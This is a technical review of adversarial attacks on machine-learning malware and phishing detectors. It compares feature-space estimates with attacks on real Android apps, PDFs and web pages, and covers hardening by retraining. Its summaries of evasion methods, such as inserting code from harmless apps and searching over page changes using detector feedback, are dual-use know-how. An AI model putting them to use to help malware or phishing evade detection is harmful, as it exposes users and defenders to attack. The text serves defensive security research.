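A real attack can succeed where a study's feature-space attack failed, but it can't beat a thorough feature-space search under correct constraints. Building the object may change extra features in the attacker's favour, or the study may have limited its feature-space attack in ways that don't apply to a real attacker. The clearest case is Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector from the first section. It looked robust when researchers counted how many features an attacker had to change, but it missed every modified app a later team managed to build.

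### Changes the attacker didn't ask for

Suppose an attacker wants to switch on the feature for one system call in a malicious app. The new code has to pass valid values to the call and may have to import other components, and each addition can switch on more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the vector of side-effect features, the detector receives this vector for the finished app z′:

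φ(z′) = x + δ + η

The same code can have different by-products in different apps. If the code imports a component that one app already contains, the feature for that component stays at 1 in that app, but it changes from 0 to 1 in an app that lacks the component. The attacker usually can't calculate the by-products, η, in advance, because no formula covers everything that keeps an app valid and working. By-products also don't follow the direction of the attack, so they can raise or lower the malicious score.

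How much η matters depends on the attack method. In a comparison of published attacks, Pierazzi and colleagues list η as zero for images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately, and for an attack that adds bytes to the end of Windows programs. They list it as nonzero for their own Android attack, an earlier Android attack and an attack on JavaScript. They put it at about zero for EvadeML, which searches among real PDFs. PDFs can still have large by-products if the attacker first picks a vector and then builds a file to match it, as with the file in the previous section that grew to almost ten times its size.

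### An example with a linear detector

A linear detector gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an object has. In this invented example, a total above zero means "malicious", and the unaltered malware scores +1.0. The attacker wants to add one feature with a weight of −0.8.

| Version | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | | +1.0 | Malicious |
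| Feature-space prediction | 1.0 − 0.8 | +0.2 | Malicious |
| Built, with by-products of −0.3 and +0.05 | 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.05 | −0.05 | Harmless |
| Built, with a by-product of +0.1 | 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 | +0.3 | Malicious |
| Feature-space attack that may add both helpful features | 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.3 | −0.1 | Harmless |

A study that allowed only one feature to change would give this malware a score of +0.2 and count it as detected. The real file scores −0.05 and evades detection, because building it also added a second feature that lowered the score further. A different by-product could instead make the real file score higher than predicted, which would make it easier to detect.

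A feature-space attack that can change both helpful features reaches −0.1, which is lower than any real file in the table. The real attack was therefore stronger only than a feature-space attack limited to changing one feature.

### What the theorem rules out

The first section mentioned a theorem that links the two kinds of attack. Let Γ be everything a real object has to satisfy, including the attacker's available changes and the malware's function, and let Ω be the feature-space constraints that follow from Γ. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasion can exist only if this condition holds:

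there is a change δ that satisfies Ω, with f(x + δ) < 0

Any real object that evades the detector has a feature vector x + δ†, where x is the original vector. The object satisfies Γ, so δ† satisfies every rule that follows from Γ. The detector classifies the object as harmless, so f(x + δ†) is below zero. A feature-space attacker could therefore have chosen δ† directly.

Because δ† includes the by-products in this argument, the theorem requires only that some allowed change lead to the same vector as the real attack. The real attack doesn't have to match the change the attacker originally intended.

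If a study finds a real evasion that its feature-space attack missed, that attack must be a flawed predictor of real attacks. It may limit changes more tightly than a real attacker has to, or wrongly rule out feature vectors that real objects have. Its search may also be too weak. C-PGD, for example, found no valid evasions of a botnet detector that another attack evaded every time.

A feature-space evasion can exist without any real one, so the converse of the theorem is false. A second theorem in the same work shows that a feature-space evasion does guarantee a real one if the attacker knows how to produce every change that Ω allows, exactly and without by-products. Attackers can nearly do this with image pixels but rarely with software.

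The aim of the attack also affects what by-products can do. A maximum-confidence attack looks for the δ* that makes the score as low as possible under Ω. Building the object then gives a score that can't be lower:

f(x + δ* + η) ≥ f(x + δ*)

The built object's vector also satisfies Ω, so its score cannot be lower than the one δ* achieves, because δ* is the best choice under Ω. In the linear example, the best feature-space score is −0.1, and the by-product of +0.05 raises it to −0.05, so the attack still evades but with less confidence.

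A low-confidence attack stops as soon as the score drops below zero. By-products can then raise the score back above zero or lower it further. An attacker who expects by-products that raise the score can aim well below zero to leave a margin, although the extra changes may add more by-products.

### Why Sec-SVM looked more robust than it was

Drebin uses a linear model, so an attacker can make a lot of progress by changing a few features with large weights. Sec-SVM limits the size of every weight. If no weight can exceed k, changing m yes-or-no features lowers the score by at most mk. Malware with a score of s therefore needs at least this many changes:

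m ≥ s / k

Suppose an app has a score of 5. If the largest weight is 2.5, two changes might be enough to bring the score down to zero. If Sec-SVM caps every weight at 0.25, the attacker needs at least 20 changes. A test that allows ten changes would then correctly show that the app can't evade Sec-SVM within that limit.

The Sec-SVM paper measures an attacker's effort by the size of the change in feature space. But one piece of code copied from a harmless app can add many features at once, so an attacker may be able to change 20 features with only one or two insertions.

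Pierazzi's team tested this with 170,257 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They trained Drebin and Sec-SVM on about two thirds of the apps and attacked malware from the rest. The attacker knew the features and every weight. The attack copied code from harmless apps into the malware in places where it would never run, so the malware's own code worked as before.

Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading Drebin, over 50 on average. But the finished apps were similar in size and other overall statistics to those that evaded Drebin, and most stayed within the range of harmless apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Every app the team built evaded its target, and they concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

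The experiment supports that conclusion for this type of attacker. A budget of 20 features could still be sensible for an attacker who has to add each feature by hand, but not for one with software that adds them in bulk.

The end-to-end rates in the first section count build failures as failed evasions, and these failures were more common against Sec-SVM. But the rates leave out the malware each detector missed before the attack, which was 622 apps for Drebin and 1,844 for Sec-SVM. The last column here includes those apps.

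| Detector and attack | Detected before attack | Built without errors (%) | Modified apps that evaded (approx.) | All malware missed, of 5,952 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, just past the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5 | 4,770 | 90.6 |
| Drebin, well past it | 5,330 | 85.0 | 4,530 | 86.6 |
| Sec-SVM, just past the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4 | 3,300 | 86.5 |
| Sec-SVM, well past it | 4,108 | 73.3 | 3,010 | 81.6 |

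Sec-SVM reduced the attack's success by 9 to 12 percentage points on malware it had detected. Across all the malware in the test, it let through only 4 to 5 points less than Drebin, because it had missed more before the attack. A different detection threshold would change both numbers, so they aren't enough to determine which detector is better. Still, the defence gained little in this experiment, even counting every build failure as a failed attack.

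The attacked apps came from the same period as the training data. With newer malware, Pierazzi's team couldn't have told whether an app evaded detection because of the attack or because malware had changed since the training data was collected. Using apps from the same period also makes the attacker's job harder, since the detectors are likely to be more confident about apps like those they trained on. However, few attackers would know every weight in a detector, and the team used only the smoke test described earlier to check that the apps still worked.

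### Did by-products help the Android attack?

The experiment doesn't answer this, because the team estimated by-products before building anything. They inserted each piece of code into a nearly empty app, recorded every feature it switched on, and discarded pieces that made the app look more malicious overall. The attack then combined pieces until the predicted vector, including by-products, had a harmless score.

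The selection had removed pieces of code whose by-products cancelled their benefit, so the by-products left in the finished apps were not random and should be less harmful to the attack. But the team doesn't report how the intended features would have scored alone.

That comparison would need a second prediction for each app, with η set to zero. If the intended features alone left some apps above the threshold, but those apps evaded detection once built, by-products would have made the real attack stronger. From the combined prediction alone, we can tell that the estimates were good enough for every built app to evade, but not whether by-products helped.

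The team's "high-confidence" attack doesn't resolve this question either. It targets a score typical of harmless apps rather than the lowest possible score, because extra changes might make an app look suspicious or fail to build. By-products could therefore still lower the score below that target.

In an extended version published in 2025, Jacopo Cortellazzi, Pierazzi and colleagues again found that evading a leading detector and its hardened version is feasible, using a dataset of about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They automatically generated thousands of modified apps, taking a few minutes each on average, and describe the threat as realistic.

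*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), however, describes existing attacks on real Android apps, including this type, as largely impractical. Most insert whole modules from harmless apps, which brings in many side-effect features and often makes the build fail. Attacks that insert only a few types of component have limited effect. The paper also criticises attacks that rewrite the app's code to disguise it, because the rewriting is brittle.

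The build failures in the Sec-SVM experiment fit that criticism. They matter less to an attacker with thousands of malicious apps, who can discard the ones that fail, than to one who needs a particular app to work. An earlier Android attack that also moved code between programs was much less reliable. According to Pierazzi's team, it broke most of the apps it changed, on average after a little over ten changes, so it would probably not have evaded Sec-SVM.

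*Defending against Adversarial Malware Attacks on ML-based Android Malware Detection Systems* (2025) notes that proposed Android defences still focus mainly on feature-space attacks, so most lag behind attacks on real apps.

### A 100% success rate that is really lower

Another Android attack, HRAT, has a higher reported success rate on real apps than in feature space, but only because the two rates have different denominators. The abstract of *Structural attack against graph based android malware detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates of over 90% in feature space and up to 100% in problem space (real apps).

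HRAT attacks detectors that examine an app's function call graph, a map of which functions call which others. One target, Malscan, measures how central certain functions are in the graph. Another, MaMaDroid, sorts functions into families and records how likely a call from one family is to reach each of the others. A third target combines Malscan with APIGraph, which treats functions with similar purposes as one.

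Zhao (2025), in *Defending Against Stealthy Mobile Malware*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full results. HRAT starts with N malicious apps that the detector catches. It edits their graphs, and N₁ of them evade. The team turns N₂ of those into real apps, and N₃ of the real apps run and evade. The thesis reports these three rates:

- Feature-space rate: N₁ / N
- Rebuilding rate: N₂ / N₁
- Problem-space rate: N₃ / N₂

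The problem-space rate is therefore a built-only rate, and it excludes every app that failed to evade in feature space. Multiplying all three gives N₃ / N, the end-to-end rate. The thesis tests malware from the same period as the training data and also later malware, with results such as these:

| Detector | Test malware | Feature-space rate (%) | Rebuilding rate (%) | Problem-space rate (%) | End-to-end rate (%) |
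|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malscan | Same period | 82.50 | 91.31 | 100 | 75.3 |
| Malscan | Later | 94.23 | 96.71 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Malscan with APIGraph | Same period | 89.67 | 97.50 | 100 | 87.4 |
| Malscan with APIGraph | Later | 99.57 | 98.93 | 100 | 98.5 |
| MaMaDroid | Same period | 71.42 | 87.88 | 100 | 62.8 |
| MaMaDroid | Later | 99.94 | 94.95 | 100 | 94.9 |

In all nine tests in the thesis, including three not shown here, HRAT's feature-space success rate is 1 to 11 percentage points higher than its end-to-end rate. The attack keeps most of its success on real apps.

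The test also couldn't have shown a gain, because the team built real apps only from graphs that had already evaded. To find apps that evade after their graphs fail, researchers would have to build apps from the failed graphs too.

HRAT probably has almost no side-effect features to gain from, because it edits the same graph that the detectors read, and each graph edit has a matching edit to the app's code. Zhao compared the planned and finished versions of 40 apps and found the same graphs and features in both, so η in the equation above was zero. When η is zero, the detector must give the finished app the same verdict as the planned graph, so a built-only evasion rate of 100% is almost guaranteed.

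The thesis also has an example of a misleading budget. Its feature-space rates count only evasions that take at most 500 changes. Zhao let HRAT continue on 50 apps that hadn't evaded by then, and all of them eventually did, after between 635 and 4,091 changes. A real attacker willing to make that many changes could therefore exceed the published 71.42% feature-space rate for MaMaDroid, if the apps still built and worked. The attack would still be no stronger than a feature-space attack with the same budget.

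### Did the rebuilt apps still work?

The 100% problem-space rate is supposed to include only apps that run, but Zhao's own checks raise doubts about it. Zhao tested by hand the 35 of the 40 apps that had fewer than ten changes. Two crashed, although their original versions ran normally. The changes had broken reflection, which lets an app look up a function by name while it is running.

The other five apps were too heavily obfuscated to test by hand. An automated tool triggered only about a quarter of their modified functions and found no change in behaviour in the parts it reached.

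If 33 out of 35 is typical, counting only working apps would lower the end-to-end success rate against Malscan on later malware from 91.1% to about 86%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the same adjustment may overstate the success of attacks on MaMaDroid, because evading MaMaDroid took about 35 changes on average, while the hand-tested apps had fewer than ten.

Zhao also tested HRAT on malware whose developers had already disguised its code. When they had only renamed functions, HRAT evaded both Malscan and MaMaDroid every time. When they had encrypted text in the code, HRAT evaded Malscan for 93.94% of apps and MaMaDroid for 87.11%. Encryption can hide the names of functions the app calls, so the graph HRAT edits may be missing some of those calls.

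### The better feature-space attack can be the worse real one

For comparison, Zhao ran three simpler methods that make the same four types of edit as HRAT but choose between them differently. These are the results on Malscan with later malware:

| Method | Feature-space rate (%) | Rebuilding rate (%) | End-to-end rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRAT | 94.23 | 96.71 | 91.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 87.13 | 62.56 | 54.5 |
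| Evolutionary programming | 76.63 | 94.21 | 72.2 |
| Hill climbing | 75.80 | 97.89 | 74.2 |

Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step that makes things worse, beats hill climbing by 11 points in feature space but trails it by almost 20 points on real apps. The problem-space rate is 100% for all four methods, so it doesn't distinguish them. Choosing among the three simpler methods by feature-space rate would select the weakest real attack.

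Zhao attributes rebuilding failures mainly to anti-repackaging protections in the apps, but these can't fully explain the failures here. HRAT rebuilt 91.1% of the test malware, so at most 8.9% can have protections that always prevent rebuilding. Simulated annealing found evading graphs for 87.13% of the malware but couldn't rebuild 37.44% of those, or 32.6% of the whole set. Most of its failures must therefore depend on the particular edits. Simulated annealing also needed more edits than HRAT, and the Sec-SVM results suggest that more edits mean more failures.

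### Android HIV, in 2018 and later

An older attack shows how far a real result can fall below the feature-space one. *Android HIV* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to attack detectors that use an app's program code as well as its manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The study used 5,879 malicious apps and software that calculates the changes, edits the code and rebuilds the app. The paper reports that detection fell from 96% to 1% for MaMaDroid and from 97% to 1% for Drebin.

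Chen and colleagues' attack on MaMaDroid had to handle features that depend on each other. Suppose one family of functions makes ten calls, six to family A and four to family B. MaMaDroid records the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the attacker adds ten calls to B, the family now makes 6 of its 20 calls to A and 14 to B, so the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. Raising the value for B always lowers the value for A. To account for this, Chen and colleagues adapted two attacks from image recognition so that the probabilities for each family's calls must add up to 1.

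The number of calls also has to be whole. An attack can't set B to exactly 0.65 by adding calls to B alone, because seven extra calls give 11/17, or about 0.647, and eight give 12/18, or about 0.667. Such a small difference can decide whether the real app evades detection, but only if the planned vector is very close to the detector's threshold. Chen's team therefore calculated the changes as numbers of calls.

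Zhao later compared Android HIV with HRAT on MaMaDroid. Chen's software was not public, so Zhao had to rewrite the attack from its description. The results on later malware were these:

| Attack | Feature-space rate (%) | Rebuilding rate (%) | Problem-space rate (%) | End-to-end rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRAT | 99.94 | 94.95 | 100 | 94.9 |
| Android HIV, rewritten | 96.02 | 87.64 | 37.67 | 31.7 |

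HRAT and Android HIV have success rates less than four percentage points apart in feature space, but HRAT succeeds about three times as often on real apps. For Android HIV, the feature-space rate overstates end-to-end success by 64 percentage points, or a factor of about three. Most of that gap comes from rebuilt apps that the detector still caught or that no longer ran, since rebuilding failures alone would have reduced the rate only to 84.2%.

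Zhao's explanation is that Android HIV can change only a limited number of functions and can't keep the real app consistent with the planned features. If so, the unplanned differences mostly hurt the attack, whereas the side effects in the linear example happened to help it.

The low rate for Android HIV is hard to reconcile with the original report that MaMaDroid detected only 1% of the altered malware. Zhao may not have reproduced every detail of the attack. Zhao's version of MaMaDroid also classifies an app by the single most similar app in its training data, while Chen's team names a random forest as MaMaDroid's model. Relying on one neighbouring app may make the detector more sensitive to small mismatches. The 31.7% therefore measures the rewritten attack against this detector, and other versions of Android HIV may keep more of their success.

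## How much do phishing evasions shrink when the web page itself must change?

The size of the drop in evasion depends mostly on how good the attack on the real page is. In one direct comparison, simple changes to phishing sites left detection rates 32 to 91 percentage points higher than edits to the feature vector did. But on one of that study's two datasets, a later attack that used feedback from the detector closed the gap, and its altered pages evaded all six detectors tested.

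### What detectors read and what phishers control

A phishing detector can use the address of a site, the code of the page, and outside data about the domain, such as its age. Some also compare screenshots, but the studies in this section leave those out. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, group features by how long a phisher would need to change them:

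| Group | Examples | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Where links lead, where forms send data, the site's security certificate | Hours to days |
| Semi-domain | Length of the domain's registration, presence in Google's index | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic, page rank | Weeks to months |

Most phishing campaigns are too short for attackers to alter features that take years to change. Allagan and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% were over within 72 hours. A feature vector with a ten-year-old domain satisfies the usual validity rules, but an attacker who registers a domain today can't wait ten years for it to age.

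Phishers can sometimes get around these limits by using another site's reputation. A page on a hacked website has that website's domain age, and a shortened link may lead the detector to look up the shortening service instead of the phishing site.

### Three places to make a change

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, distinguish three points at which an attacker can interfere:

- The website: the attacker changes the address or the page itself, which makes this a problem-space attack.
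- Preprocessing: the attacker tampers with feature extraction, but the result must still pass consistency checks. This resembles a constrained feature-space attack.
- The feature vector: the attacker changes the numbers after all the checks, so they need not match any possible page.

They argue that the second and third kinds are realistic if the attacker has broken into the detector, for example on a hacked device, and that this restores the value of earlier feature-space studies. Such an attacker doesn't need a matching page to exist, but could probably overwrite the detector's verdict directly. Someone who already controls the victim's device also has less need for a phishing page. The paper itself calls this kind of access very unlikely in phishing.

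Before *SpacePhish*, no study had fairly compared the two kinds of attack on phishing detectors. Of the 14 earlier studies it lists, eight changed only features and five changed only real addresses or pages. One did both, but on different datasets. In 2016, Liang and colleagues evaded the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser, using more than 24 hours of queries. A year later, the researchers who built the δPhish dataset evaded their own detectors by changing up to ten features directly.

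### Eighteen detectors and twelve attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues used two datasets. One was δPhish, which has 1,012 phishing pages and 5,511 harmless ones, and the other was a sample of 2,000 phishing and 2,000 harmless pages from a larger collection they call Zenodo. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network, using either 35 features of the address and domain, 22 features of the page, or all 57. They retrained each of the resulting 18 detectors 50 times on different random splits of the data.

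In each dataset, the 12 attacks targeted 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught. The attacks come in four families, each with versions aimed at the address, the page or both. In the family that takes the least effort, the phisher gets no feedback and guesses that the detector considers the length of the address and the balance between internal and external links. In the second family, the phisher also knows the detector's thresholds for these two features.

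The preprocessing attacks set features to the values the team expected from such website changes. The feature-vector attacks switch up to 47 of the 57 features to values typical of harmless sites.

The table gives the share of phishing pages caught by the detectors with all 57 features when the attack targeted both the address and the page.

| Data and model | No attack (%) | Cheap website attack (%) | Website attack, thresholds known (%) | Preprocessing attack (%) | Feature-vector attack (%) |
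|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, neural network | 95 | 84 | 87 | 82 | 4 |
| δPhish, random forest | 95 | 77 | 92 | 86 | 0 |
| δPhish, logistic regression | 86 | 36 | 63 | 32 | 0 |
| Zenodo, neural network | 97 | 94 | 83 | 99 | 15 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 97 | 94 | 94 | 21 | 3 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 98 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 0 |

The low-effort website attack lowered detection by 3 to 66 points, while the feature-vector attack lowered it by 82 to 98 points. Part of this gap comes from the number of features each attack changes, since the website attack targets two and the feature-vector attack changes 47. A more ambitious phisher could change many of the other features on a real page. The feature-vector attack also left domain age, DNS records and page rank alone, which are among the hardest features to change.

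The preprocessing attack is a closer comparison with the website attack that knows the thresholds, because it is meant to predict the effect of similar changes. For the random forest on δPhish, the predicted detection rate was 86%, fairly close to the 92% measured on the altered pages. For the random forest on Zenodo, the prediction was far too low, at 21% against 94%. For the neural network on Zenodo, it was too high, at 99% against 83%, so the website attack was stronger than predicted.

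The paper's description of the preprocessing attacks may also contain a mistake. It lists the same feature changes for the version aimed at the address and the version aimed at both. Yet the random forest on Zenodo caught 65% of pages under the first and 21% under the second, so at least one list must be wrong.

A real attack could backfire if changing one feature also changes others as a side effect. All three Zenodo detectors that used only address and domain features caught 95% to 97% of the original pages, or slightly more, and 100% after the phisher shortened the address. The feature-vector attack reduced detection by the same detectors to between 0% and 18%. A likely reason is that shortening a real address also switches on a feature for link-shortening services, which counts as a sign of phishing. The feature-vector attack could make the address look short without switching on that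 feature.

### What the 3% to 10% figure leaves out

The abstract of *SpacePhish* reports that realistic attacks reduce detection by 3% to 10%, and that some detectors are "immune" to the most realistic attacks, with a p-value of 0.22. Some of the results above fall outside that range. Logistic regression lost 50 points on δPhish and 66 on Zenodo, and the random forest lost 18 on δPhish. The range may come from the random forests that use only features of the page, for which the text reports drops of 10% and 3%.

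The p-value of 0.22 is for one detector, the random forest with all 57 features on Zenodo. Its average detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, as did the neural network's, but the neural network's p-value was 0.002. The p-values differ because the forest's results varied more across the 50 trials, with a standard deviation under attack of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the network.

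The forest's detection rate on altered pages can average 94% with a standard deviation of 17 points only if it caught fewer than half of them in at least one trial. The attack probably had little effect on most trained versions of the forest but badly weakened a few. The forest is therefore not immune, which would matter to an organisation that happened to deploy one of the weak versions.

Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against dismissing small drops in detection. Phishers create thousands of sites every day, and these changes take a few lines of code, so even a one-point drop could let many pages through.

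### One better page change

In 2024, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, in *Multi-SpacePhish*, extended the experiment with 37 new ways to alter the page's code, 24 of which a phisher can use without access to the detector. They also tried six new changes to the address. The most effective page change adds material that visitors can't see. These are the detection rates for the detectors with all 57 features:

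| Data and model | Cheap website attack, 2022 (%) | Invisible page change, 2024 (%) | Feature-vector attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, neural network | 84 | 22 | 4 |
| δPhish, random forest | 77 | 4 | 0 |
| δPhish, logistic regression | 36 | 17 | 0 |
| Zenodo, neural network | 94 | 86 | 15 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 32 | 95 | 0 |

For the random forest on δPhish, this one change cut the gap between the real attack and the feature-vector attack from 77 points to 4. The attack still had to produce a real page, and the detector was of the same kind, so most of the original gap came from choosing a poor change to the page.

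On Zenodo, these detectors dropped only 1 to 11 points after the same change. Changing the page probably had less effect there because the detectors relied more on the address. Detectors that used only address and domain features caught 95% to 98% of Zenodo's phishing pages but just 24% to 55% of δPhish's.

The researchers picked out this change after seeing the results, which a phisher without feedback couldn't do. The δPhish results cover 22 of the new page changes. Against the random forest with all the features, the typical change lowered detection by about one point and only two lowered it by more than ten, so a phisher who picked one at random would usually have gained almost nothing.

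Guessing can also backfire. One change that disguises the page's code led all three page-only detectors on δPhish to catch every page, while those on Zenodo caught none. In another test, on eight detectors from a security competition, the invisible change cut two detectors' average confidence that a page was phishing from about 0.9 to 0.02 but barely affected four others.

The abstract of *Multi-SpacePhish* also reports that attacks combining website changes with interference in preprocessing cut the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. This doesn't show a benefit from combining them, because the invisible page change alone had already cut the detection rate to 0 for the same kind of detector, a page-only random forest on δPhish.

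Yuan and colleagues also conclude that some website attacks evade detection better than attacks inside the detector. But they compared the website attacks with new versions of the inside attacks, most of which did much less damage than the original feature-vector attack, so the result isn't evidence that attacks using real pages can do better than an unrestricted feature-space attack.

### What feedback adds

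Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, gave the phisher a way to choose among changes. They designed 14 new page changes that should preserve the page's appearance and function, and let the attacker see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The search works like this:

1. Try each change that only needs to be made once, and keep it if the score falls.
2. Starting from the best page so far, try each change that can be useful more than once.
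3. Keep the version with the lowest score if it improves on the current best, and repeat the second step.

The search was limited to 36 queries per page, with 11 for the first step and 25 for five rounds of five changes, but about 30 were enough. The team compared this search with the earlier page change from *SpacePhish*, which they reran on their own detectors. All the detectors used δPhish data.

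| Model and features | No attack (%) | *SpacePhish* page change (%) | Search with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, page only | 81 | 33 | 0 |
| Neural network, all | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Random forest, page only | 95 | 90 | 0 |
| Random forest, all | 97 | 96 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, page only | 72 | 51 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, all | 86 | 77 | 0 |

The two studies are similar enough to compare on this dataset. They used the same three kinds of model, the same features and 100 phishing pages chosen in the same way. But Montaruli's team trained their own copies of the models and set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. When they reran the *SpacePhish* page change, all six detection rates were within about six percentage points of the original results, so the copies seem to respond much like the originals.

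For these six detectors, feature-space attacks predicted well what a phisher with feedback could do. In *SpacePhish*, the feature-vector attack on page features left detection at 0% or 1%. Attacks using real pages later reduced it to 0%.

A weak attack on real pages, like a constrained search in feature space, gives only a lower bound on attack success. In the rerun, the *SpacePhish* page change lowered the random forest's detection rate by just one point, from 97% to 96%. If that were the limit for real pages, the feature-space result would be almost entirely exaggerated.

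Montaruli and colleagues didn't test Zenodo, so the match doesn't extend to it. Detectors there rely more on the address, and this attack changes only the page. The invisible page change had a much smaller effect on Zenodo, which is a reason to doubt that the same search would reach 0% there.

The experiment also introduced feedback and better page changes together, so it can't separate their effects. After the first 11 queries, average detection was already below 50% for five of the detectors and at 53% for the sixth. The invisible change in *Multi-SpacePhish* reduced a similar forest's detection to 4% without any queries, so a phisher who knows a good change doesn't always need feedback.

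How realistic the feedback is depends on where the detector runs. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a phisher who shares a link on social media doesn't know which detector each victim uses. Montaruli and colleagues consider detectors that anyone can query as an online service. An attacker can also experiment with a detector built into a browser, as Liang and colleagues did with Chrome, but the browser may show only a warning, not a score. Montaruli's team think their method could be adapted to work with verdicts alone, but they leave that to future work.

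### How much would an evasion cost?

Both studies of real pages treat a change as either possible or impossible for a given attacker. Allagan and colleagues instead score each change by how burdensome it is for the attacker. Their dataset, UCI Phishing Websites, describes each of 11,055 websites with 30 features. A feature is −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is neutral and 1 if it looks legitimate.

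One unit of cost stands for a change that a phisher could make within a day. Moving a surface feature up by one step costs 1, a semi-domain feature 3 and an infrastructure feature 4. The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a phishing site with feature vector x is the total price of the cheapest set of changes that evades the detector:

MEC(x) = minimum of C(x → x′), subject to f(x′) < 0

Here C is the total cost of the changes, and f is the detector's score, as in earlier sections. Suppose a site's certificate and domain-age features are both −1. Making the certificate look fully legitimate takes two steps and costs 2, while doing the same for the domain's age costs 8. If either change alone would evade the detector, and nothing with a lower cost would, the site's MEC is 2.

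The phisher in this model can only make features look more legitimate. The four detectors were logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees, and each had an AUC of at least 0.979 on unaltered data. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four had caught, a search tried combinations of feature changes in order of effort, up to a total effort score of 18.

With all 30 features, the median MEC was 2 for every detector, and every site had an evasion within the limit. Between 82% and 96% of the individual changes in the lowest-MEC evasions involved the three features that the attack on that detector changed most often. The paper's summary describes this as over 80% of those evasions concentrating on three features. For one of the boosted-tree models, the three were where the links lead, where the forms send data and the state of the certificate, all of which are surface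 features.

The study also tests a stricter set of rules that forbids giving infrastructure features fully legitimate values. This made no site safe when the detectors used all 30 features, because the easy evasions were still available. It helped only when the detectors used a set of eight features weighted towards infrastructure. In that case, 17% to 19% of the sites had no evasion against the three tree-based detectors, but every site could still evade logistic regression.

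The tree-based detectors gained that protection but were 5 to 6 points less accurate with eight features than with 30. The median cost of evading them also stayed at 2 for the sites that could still do so. The eight features still included the certificate, and nearly all the lowest-cost evasions started by changing it. The sites without an evasion were mainly those whose certificates already looked legitimate, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement left to make.

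The median of 2 depends on the difficulty score the team assigned to each kind of change. When they doubled the scores for surface changes, the median for one detector doubled to 4. The ranking of features by difficulty is more informative than the median, which doesn't measure money or working hours.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features limits robustness more than the choice of model does. They back this with a short proof that if the lowest-cost single change lets a share α of the detected sites evade, then at least that share has an MEC no higher than the cost of that change. The proof is correct, but α depends on the detector, so it doesn't rule out a model that few sites can evade at that cost. The evidence against such a model is that four detectors gave the same median, but none of them had been hardened.

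The study changes feature values without building pages. Allagan and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate of what phishers can do, since real phishers can also add harmless-looking material. But the search assumes that each feature can change on its own, which can make evasion look easier than it is. In *SpacePhish*, shortening a real address made some detectors better at catching the page. A change with a cost of 2 in this model might likewise have a side effect on a real site that takes more work to undo.

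## Does training against feature-space attacks protect against real ones?

It can, but published results range from full protection to none. Hardening a detector on feature-space examples has worked best when the attack used to make them changed the same features as the realistic one, or when researchers stopped it from changing features the malware needs. Hardening on a real attack isn't always better, because the detector may learn to recognise that attack and little else.

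Retraining can test whether defending against a feature-space attack also protects against real ones, which comparing success rates cannot. Suppose a feature-space attack evades a botnet detector 90% of the time and the best real attack only 30%. The first rate overstates real success threefold, but if both attacks work by raising the same byte count, a detector that stops relying on that count will resist both. Suppose instead that two attacks on an Android detector each succeed 90% of the time. The feature-space attack removes permissions that the malware needs, and the real one adds harmless code. Training on the first attack may do nothing against the second, even though their success rates match.

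### Retraining PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues ran this test on the four PDF detectors they had attacked with EvadeML. They retrained two versions of each detector, one using a feature-space attack and the other using EvadeML. For each version, they repeatedly attacked the detector and retrained it on the resulting vectors, labelled as malicious. Then they ran EvadeML against the retrained detectors on 100 malicious test files. The table shows the share of those files that EvadeML failed to turn into working evasions.

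| Detector | No retraining (%) | Retrained in feature space (%) | Retrained on EvadeML (%) | Retrained in feature space, conserved features fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFrate, numerical | 2 | 100 | 96 | Not applicable |
| PDFrate, binary | 100 | 100 | Not needed | 100 |

SL2013 and Hidost, which examine a PDF's structure, gained much less from plain feature-space retraining than from retraining with EvadeML. For numerical PDFrate, which measures a file's contents, feature-space retraining did better, but by only four files.

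Retraining on EvadeML has an advantage in this comparison because the detector is then tested against the same attack with the same settings. But it used only 40 malicious files, while feature-space retraining could draw on all 5,586 in the training data. Feature-space retraining still scored 34 points lower on SL2013 and 28 points lower on Hidost.

Numerical PDFrate reached 100%, but its AUC on ordinary files fell from over 99.9% to just under 99%. Most of the drop was at low false-alarm rates, where an antivirus product has to operate. Retraining on EvadeML kept the AUC above 99.99%. A detector that flags more files of every kind also catches more attacks, which may account for part of the 100%.

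### Features that malware can't do without

Plain feature-space attacks can switch off features that a malicious file needs. Tong and colleagues call a feature "conserved" if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malware. SL2013, for example, has a feature for the path to a script that runs when someone opens the PDF. If the malware relies on that script, switching the feature off produces the vector of a harmless file. Training on such vectors teaches the detector to flag files that no attacker would send.

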